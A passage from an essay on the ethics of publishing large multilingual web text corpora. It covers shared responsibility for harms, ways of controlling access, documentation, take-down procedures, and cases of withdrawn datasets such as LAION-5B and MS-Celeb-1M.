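The release could still reduce total use of harmful text if people switched to it. Suppose 100 teams train on the older corpora, with 60.7 harmful documents per team, for a total of 100 × 60.7 = 6,070 uses of a harmful document. The new filter catches half of the harmful documents, leaving 50 in the new dataset. If half the teams switch, the total falls to 50 × 60.7 + 50 × 50 = 5,535. If the new dataset also attracts 20 teams that would not otherwise have trained a model, they add 1,000 uses, and the total rises to 6,535. A builder who says that a cleaner dataset reduces risk therefore needs evidence that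 people are giving up the older ones.

The amount of new text a dataset adds also changes as other datasets come out. HPLT 3.0 came out after DCAD-2000 and overlaps with it, so if DCAD-2000 were withdrawn, most of its German text would remain available. The same may not be true of languages that HPLT doesn't cover. For languages in both datasets, each team can now argue that its own copy makes no difference because the other team's copy exists.

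### "If we don't, others will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses such as "somebody else will do it anyway" and "my share is too small to matter" in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it".

The excuse that somebody else would have published the text anyway is probably true of English web text, which several groups have published. It is much less likely to be true of small languages, where the lack of other sources is the main reason for release. If somebody else would have published the text, the release adds no benefit as well as no harm, so a builder can't use this excuse and also claim that speakers depend on the release.

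Even if someone else would have released the same data, that may not excuse releasing it. Most people would blame someone who buys a stolen bicycle, even if another buyer would have come along within the hour. Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he took this excuse more seriously than many philosophers do, but he also counted an act's influence on other people. A refusal can encourage others to refuse, and taking part can make a practice seem normal. When a major conference accepts a 46-terabyte dataset with a one-paragraph ethics statement, later teams have less reason to write a more thorough one.

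A better version of the argument is that somebody less careful would otherwise release a similar dataset. This can justify a release if the careful dataset draws users away from the careless one, as in the calculation with 100 teams. Oepen and colleagues have a stronger case than Shen and colleagues because they applied old crawling refusals and removed leaked passwords.

### Shares too small to notice

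Glover tested the excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to count by imagining a village where 100 people sit down to lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody. Yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, even when nobody could detect that fraction alone.

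In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but who together cause agony. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could notice the effect of that act alone.

A translator whose fees fall because of AI can't blame any single corpus, but by Glover's reasoning, each builder is still responsible for a fraction of her loss and of every other translator's. Small harms add up in a dataset of 8.63 billion documents. If publishing each one caused its author one second of annoyance, the total would be about 273 years. Benefits add up in the same way, so this reasoning doesn't automatically count against release, but a builder who counts small benefits must also count small harms.

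Some harms can't be divided among the publishers involved. If five corpora contain a sick woman's name and diagnosis, anyone can find them as long as one copy remains, so no publisher can protect her alone. In such cases, Parfit looked for the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here that group is all five publishers, so each of them takes part in harming her.

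A publisher could reasonably refuse to withdraw 46 terabytes of text over one page, since if it acted alone, its users would lose a corpus and the woman would gain nothing. But it still has good reason to delete the page, whatever the other publishers have done. Deleting it takes almost no effort, and she will remain in at least one of the five corpora until every publisher deletes its own copy.

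### Responsibility among many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He called this the "problem of many hands." Web corpora have the same problem, because everyone from the crawler's operator to the model's developer can reasonably say that someone else was better placed to prevent the harm.

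Responsibility doesn't necessarily shrink as more people share it. If two walkers both leave a gate open and a farmer loses his sheep, neither can excuse himself by saying he was only half to blame. Kapoor and colleagues found that developers and users of open models had no settled way of dividing responsibility for safety. They recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others. A dataset builder could do this in a few lines, for example by saying that the team removed passwords but users must mask phone numbers.

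### When an inherited fault becomes the publisher's own

A team that merges other people's corpora can't find every fault in them. It would be unfair to blame Shen and colleagues for not noticing a defamatory page in a language that none of them reads. But a fault becomes the new publisher's own, as well as the original publisher's, in several situations:

- The publisher knows about it, for example because a newspaper has publicly asked Common Crawl to remove its articles.
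- The publisher could have found it cheaply during work it was doing anyway, as with leaked passwords.
- The publisher made it worse, for instance by dropping the web addresses that people need to find their own pages.
- The publisher vouched for the data. A user who reads "Training-Ready" has been told that no further cleaning is necessary.
- The original publisher has corrected the fault, and the new one still distributes the old version.

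By this standard, DCAD-2000's builders are at fault for the documents it labels as Linear A, whichever corpus they came from, because the label appears in the team's own statistics. HPLT's builders are also at fault for the Serbian text in their Bosnian corpus, although they at least had people read a sample and published the result.

A publisher can have a duty to fix a fault even if it wasn't to blame for it. Suppose a Ghotuo speaker writes to the DCAD-2000 team to say that a page in the dataset falsely accuses her uncle of theft. The team probably had no way of knowing this before, but once it has read her letter, it is responsible for any decision to leave the page online.

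## Controlling access and removing text after release

Choices the DCAD-2000 team made before the release largely determine whether it could act on the Ghotuo speaker's letter. Without a record of where each page came from, the team may not find the page about her uncle. It also seems to let people download the files without giving a name, so it could delete the page from its server but couldn't notify people who already have a copy.

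### From open download to code only

Builders can release a dataset in several ways:

| Form of access | Protection for people in the text | Cost in reproducibility | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | None once somebody has a copy | None while the files stay online | HPLT 3.0, DCAD-2000 |
| Registration | The publisher can tell users about removals | Very small | CulturaX, OSCAR |
| Signed terms | Users must delete text on request | Outsiders have to sign before they can check a result | LINDAT |
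| Analysis on the publisher's computers | A removal reaches every user | Results can be repeated only while the service runs | HathiTrust |
| Pointers into Common Crawl | No extra copy, but the archive keeps old pages | Small, though rebuilding takes work | CCNet |
| Links to live pages | Authors can still delete their pages | Grows every year as pages vanish | LAION, RefinedGAW |
| Code only | No extra copy | Users need the same raw data and a lot of computing power | C4 at first |

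Open download is best for someone building a spelling checker at home. Oepen and colleagues distribute HPLT 3.0 this way, as about 3,000 files on a web server. The drawback is that the publisher can count downloads but doesn't know who has the data.

To download CulturaX or OSCAR, users log in to Hugging Face, give their name, email address, employer, country and purpose, and confirm that the download is legal where they live. Anyone can give a false name, so the form keeps out few people, but it gives the publisher a list of email addresses for contacting users. Arvind Narayanan points out in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* that researchers have withdrawn prominent datasets with no way to notify the people who had downloaded them. The list also needs protection, since it could reveal who wanted text in a persecuted minority's language.

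Signed terms give the publisher more control. Under the LINDAT licence, either side can end the agreement at any time by writing to the other, and the user must then destroy all copies. The publisher can therefore recall a whole collection, at least from users who comply. But a journal's reviewer has to sign before seeing the data, and a recall could leave nobody able to repeat an experiment that used the data.

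HathiTrust, a digital library of scanned books from university libraries, lets researchers analyse copyrighted volumes on its own computers and take away only the results. The same arrangement would make it simple to remove text from a web corpus, because there would be only one copy. But the publisher would have to pay for the computers, and few research groups could offer enough of them to train a language model.

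CCNet, a 2019 project at Facebook, published code and metadata that let others rebuild its cleaned text from Common Crawl's files. Pointers to these files keep working for years because Common Crawl doesn't edit old files, but they also retrieve copies of pages that their authors have since deleted. At a thousand documents per second, fetching all 8.63 billion documents in DCAD-2000 this way would take about 100 days, while fetching a small language with 3,000 pages would take a few seconds.

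A link to a live page stops working when the author deletes the page. This protects the author but gradually shrinks the dataset. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of the web pages it had sampled from 2013 were gone ten years later.

Releasing only links can also harm people. A dataset called HRT Transgender drew on YouTube videos by people undergoing hormone therapy. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) reports that when a journalist asked about their consent, the lead researcher answered that the dataset contained only links. Each video was public, but a list of them makes it much easier to find transgender people.

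Google at first released only the code for C4, its English corpus, and estimated that running it would take 335 days on a single processor. The Allen Institute for AI later ran the code and put the text online as an open download. Others couldn't rebuild HPLT 3.0 from code alone, because it uses the Internet Archive's crawls, which aren't public.

The licenses of the source corpora may limit how a builder can control access. FineWeb2's license, ODC-By, rules out terms like LINDAT's for any text taken from it. Asking for an email address probably doesn't count as an added restriction, but anyone who registers could then republish the FineWeb2 text without requiring registration.

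### The records a release needs

*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists the main subjects of dataset documentation as purpose, composition, collection, preprocessing, intended use, distribution and maintenance. These closely match the headings of a datasheet, a set of questions that Timnit Gebru and others proposed in 2018. The DCAD-2000 download page covers most of these but not maintenance.

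For a web corpus, the records should include at least:

- the web address, crawl date, upstream corpus and its version for each document, with its licence or "none found";
- the addresses of any duplicates that the builder removed;
- known faults, such as text under the wrong language;
- a contact address that several people read;
- a version history that says what changed, why, and how many documents the team removed on request.

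Langlais and colleagues recorded source addresses and licences for the vast majority of Common Corpus, so builders can keep such records even for a very large dataset.

Builders can easily forget to keep the addresses of the duplicates they remove. Penedo and colleagues apparently didn't keep them for FineWeb2. Suppose a teacher's story appears on her own site and on a fan site, and the program kept only the fan site's copy. If she searches the corpus for her own web address, she will find nothing and conclude that her story isn't there. If the program kept her copy and she asks for its removal, the builder may drop her site before removing duplicates from the next version, and the program would then keep the fan site's copy.

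Builders should store the records separately from the text, so that people can still read them after the text is withdrawn. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, looked at 38 datasets of faces and people and couldn't locate three. None had a DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to a record if the files move. Without such identifiers, the team couldn't tell which dataset a paper meant in 42 of 446 citations. FineWeb2, a more recent dataset, does have a DOI.

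The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including open-source models, to publish a summary of their training data. People who only publish datasets don't have to. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start enforcing it a year later, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

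The duty may also cover a research group that trains models, but the Commission's guidelines set a threshold of roughly 10²³ computing operations. HPLT's small test models are far below it. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each took about 6 × 2.15 billion × 100 billion, or 1.3 × 10²¹ operations.

The Commission's template for the summary asks providers to name and link to the large public datasets they used. A company that trained on DCAD-2000 can do just that, so a newspaper that wants to know whether the dataset includes its articles has to check DCAD-2000's own records. The company must also explain how it respected copyright opt-outs, which it can't do well if nobody recorded the source and date of each document.

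### Four take-down rules

| | Who can ask | What happens | Copies people already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT | Owners of the material | HPLT removes it from the next release | Unaffected |
| LINDAT | The copyright owner or the publisher | Users must delete the document within 30 days of notice | Covered |
| FineWeb2 | People who find their own personal data; website owners | They fill in a removal form; the download page gives no deadline | Not mentioned |
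| DCAD-2000 | Not stated | People can write to two of the authors | Not mentioned |

HPLT asks people who want something removed to identify themselves, name the copyrighted work and give enough information to locate it in the data. A publisher's lawyer can do this easily, but a person without technical help would struggle to search 50 terabytes.

The rule covers only material the person owns. A woman whose diagnosis appears in someone else's comment doesn't own the comment, so she has to request erasure under the GDPR instead. The publisher normally has to reply within a month. If it has to erase data it made public, it must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are using the data. The law makes an exception if erasure would seriously impair research, but removing one comment from 29 billion documents would hardly do that.

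Removal from "the next release" is also possible only if there is one. Oepen and colleagues describe HPLT 4.0 as the project's final monolingual dataset. If the rule doesn't change, a request that arrives after that release will have no effect.

The HPLT team could remove a document without waiting for a new release. The dataset's files average about 17 gigabytes, so the team could rewrite and replace only the file that contains the document. Researchers who downloaded the dataset before the change would have slightly different data from those who downloaded it afterward, but a version number and a note of the change would let them account for the difference.

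Of the four rules, only LINDAT's explicitly covers copies on users' own computers. A copyright owner can write to users directly but normally won't know who they are, so in practice the publisher has to pass on the request. The publisher can also ask users to delete any document for its own reasons, so it can help someone who doesn't own the copyright.

At first, FineWeb2's removal request form was only for people who had found their own personal data in the dataset. Penedo and colleagues later opened it to website owners. A journalist who wrote an article for someone else's site still doesn't clearly fit either category.

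Removing text from Hugging Face can take several steps because the site keeps earlier versions of files. A removed page could remain available in the history unless the publisher also discards the older versions. The file listing for *Fineweb-2* shows that its team did this on the main branch by merging the history into a single entry, though perhaps for other reasons. A publisher that also puts its rejected documents online, as FineWeb2's does, has to search those too.

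Shen and colleagues invite questions about DCAD-2000 at two researchers' university email addresses, but they don't say how they will handle removal requests. Both researchers may well help anyone who writes, but a request could go unanswered if they have changed jobs. HPLT instead uses a shared address at a university in Prague.

### Following one deletion request

Suppose the newspaper that published the Swahili article discovers that it named the wrong man as a thief. The editor deletes the article and asks Common Crawl to do the same:

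1. Common Crawl hides the page from its index and stops collecting it, but the copies from 2018 and 2024 stay in its old files. The makers of derived datasets may never hear about the request, so it stops here unless the editor writes to them too.
2. The editor fills in the FineWeb2 form, and the team removes the article from the current version. People who downloaded an earlier version still have it.
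3. DCAD-2000 doesn't change, because it contains its own copy of FineWeb2's text. The editor writes to the two researchers. They can probably find two of the three copies by their web address, but the copy that came through CC100 and MaLA may have no address and may be under Swahili's other language code. A search for the man's name would be safer.
4. CC100 and MaLA still have the article, so the editor has to contact both. Otherwise, the DCAD-2000 team could bring it back by using MaLA again for a new version.
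5. A student in Nairobi downloaded the Swahili files last year. Neither the editor nor the DCAD-2000 team knows about her, so the request can't reach her copy.

The editor has now contacted five organisations but hasn't yet written to HPLT. If the student had signed LINDAT's terms, the publisher could have written to her, and she would have had 30 days to delete the article.

None of this removes the article from models that companies have already trained. Regulators can sometimes require a company to delete its models. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission made the company Ever delete the models it had developed from its users' photos and videos, along with the uploads of users who had deactivated their accounts. However, Ever had deceived its own customers, unlike a model developer who downloaded a public corpus in good faith.

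Other websites may also list the dataset. The Danish government's catalogue entry for *Fineweb-2* describes the dataset as continuously updated, but the entry itself hasn't changed since 8 January 2025. This does little harm because the entry links to the files on Hugging Face, where people get the current version. If the catalogue had copied the files, the editor would also have had to contact the Danish government.

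*The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) calls notification of changes a missing piece of data infrastructure. For web corpora, shared removal lists could fill much of this gap. Each publisher would list the pages it had removed, and dataset builders would remove the pages on their sources' lists before every release. To avoid publishing page addresses, the lists could contain fingerprints, short codes computed from the addresses. At 32 bytes each, a million fingerprints would take only 32 megabytes.

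Anyone with an old copy could compute the same fingerprints and use the list to find the pages that people wanted removed. LAION faced a much more serious version of this problem.

### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the dataset of image links in the Kneschke case, included 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, offline.

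In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. Child protection groups supplied lists of known links and image fingerprints, which let LAION check for the images without viewing or storing them.

LAION also wanted people with derived datasets to remove the same links. A list of only those links would have been a directory of abuse images, so LAION mixed them with a much larger number of harmless ones. People could delete everything on the list from their datasets and lose very little, but someone looking for abuse images couldn't tell which links led to them. A publisher of a text corpus could use the same method to list a few medical records for removal among thousands of ordinary pages.

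The case shows that a small organisation can withdraw a huge dataset, repair it and release it again within a year. LAION had an advantage over publishers of text, because the websites that hosted the images could also take them down. But people who had already downloaded LAION-5B kept their lists of links, and some had the images too. The new release also didn't change models that companies had trained on the old one.

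### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Peng and colleagues studied what happens when researchers withdraw a dataset that others have already copied. They traced two datasets that their creators withdrew in April 2019 after a privacy investigation. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of photos of people it called celebrities, though many were private individuals. DukeMTMC was surveillance video of people on Duke University's campus.

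Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. In papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including derivatives. If the papers they didn't read were similar, the totals would be about 270 and 365. These figures are probably too low, since the team couldn't find every derived dataset and didn't count uses by companies that never publish papers.

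Most of this use was through derivatives. An earlier post from Princeton CITP reported that at least 116 of 135 papers using DukeMTMC data took it from a derived dataset. For MS-Celeb-1M, Peng and colleagues found five derived datasets still online with the original images, and 20 software projects offering models trained on them. The original dataset was also available on the Internet Archive and on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers. Luccioni and colleagues note that somebody uploaded it to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft withdrew it.

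The makers also didn't explain the withdrawals clearly. Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over", and one of DukeMTMC's makers apologised in a student newspaper. Neither dataset's own page told people to stop using the data. The MS-Celeb-1M licence banned redistribution, but it disappeared with the website, so people who found a copy elsewhere may not have known about the ban.

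Model builders may replace old text corpora sooner than researchers replace these image collections, because builders want recent text, while researchers keep using old test sets to compare results. But builders also regularly merge old corpora into new ones. DCAD-2000, for example, includes data from MaLA. Files for small languages are also easy to copy and keep, since a few gigabytes of Basque fit on a phone. A publisher therefore has the least chance of recalling text by speakers of small languages, who are the easiest to identify.

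Withdrawals can also harm research. Besides LAION and Books3, the recent cases Langlais and colleagues list include GEITje, a Dutch language model that its developer took down after complaints about its training data, and MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems that Hugging Face removed after a copyright complaint. They object that sudden removals make earlier work impossible to repeat and waste the investment of small organisations. These harms are a better reason to plan withdrawals than to keep harmful text online.

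### Proposals for retiring datasets

Luccioni and colleagues examined six image and video datasets whose makers had withdrawn or cut them. Only the makers of Tiny Images, a collection with racist and sexist labels, had asked people to delete their copies. Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone retiring a dataset should publish a report with six parts. For a web corpus, these might contain:

| Part of the report | What a corpus publisher could write |
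|---|---|
| Reasons | Which text caused harm, and to whom |
| Plan | When downloads end, and which derived datasets contain the text |
| Appeals | How a user can object, for example because a language has no other corpus |
| Timeline | A few days for leaked medical records, several months for poor labels |
| Access afterwards | Who can study a closed copy, and on what terms |
| Publication check | A request that conferences ask authors whether they used the withdrawn version |

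FaceFeels, an imaginary dataset of six million faces, illustrates the method. The lab that made it had kept the email addresses of everyone who downloaded it, so the lab could ask them all to stop using the dataset. The lab also asked a website with another copy to remove the files within 30 days and put a notice in their place. A publisher of an openly downloadable corpus could send requests only to websites hosting copies.

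The closed copy partly answers the objection from Langlais and colleagues, since researchers could still check old results. But nobody should keep child abuse images for the sake of reproducibility, even in a closed copy, and a person who asked for her medical history to be erased probably wouldn't want it kept there either.

Later proposals build on this work because practice changed little. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there was still no standard process for withdrawing datasets and that makers often withdrew them without giving a reason. It suggests that websites that host datasets should record every version and name a responsible contact. Its example of good practice is a warning against using Tiny Images on Papers with Code, a popular index of research. Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025, so a warning also needs a host that will last.

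*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a scale from updating a test set to retiring it completely. A corpus publisher could similarly withdraw one language or website and leave the rest online. Narayanan's proposals for a US research service include extra checks before anyone releases a derived dataset, because doing so essentially republishes the original. These checks would happen before copies spread, while they can still be effective.

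### When a builder can't maintain a dataset

Maintenance takes time that few funders pay for. Dataset makers told Peng and colleagues that making datasets already earned little recognition, and that having to maintain them might discourage people further. But the basic duties needn't take much time. If a removal request takes half an hour, a hundred a year would take about 50 hours. Requests are much quicker to handle if the team has stored web addresses and built a search tool before the release.

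A team that knows it can't do this should choose a form of release that requires less ongoing work from the team. It could publish only its code and annotations, leaving the text with the upstream corpora, or give the files and the authority to remove documents to an institution with permanent staff. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) likewise recommends sharing datasets through central repositories with thorough documentation. Someone has to read the requests and decide what to do, so a website that only stores files isn't enough.

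If the dataset is online and the funding has ended, the team should look for a successor and publish the date on which it will stop answering requests. Luccioni and colleagues think it may be better to retire a dataset carefully than to maintain it badly. For a multilingual corpus, the team could first retire the files in English and other large languages, whose users have plenty of alternatives. It could offer the Faroese files to a university in Tórshavn, which would understand the complaints better than the original team.

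Some teams will stop replying. *Deprecating Benchmarks* proposes letting government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations retire an abandoned test set and add it to a public list. Such a list can warn people against using a corpus, but the website that hosts the files would have to take them down. Hugging Face could write to the publisher of each large web corpus once a year and stop downloads if nobody answered within a few months. If a corpus were the only one covering a language, Hugging Face would need to make an exception or find a new maintainer.
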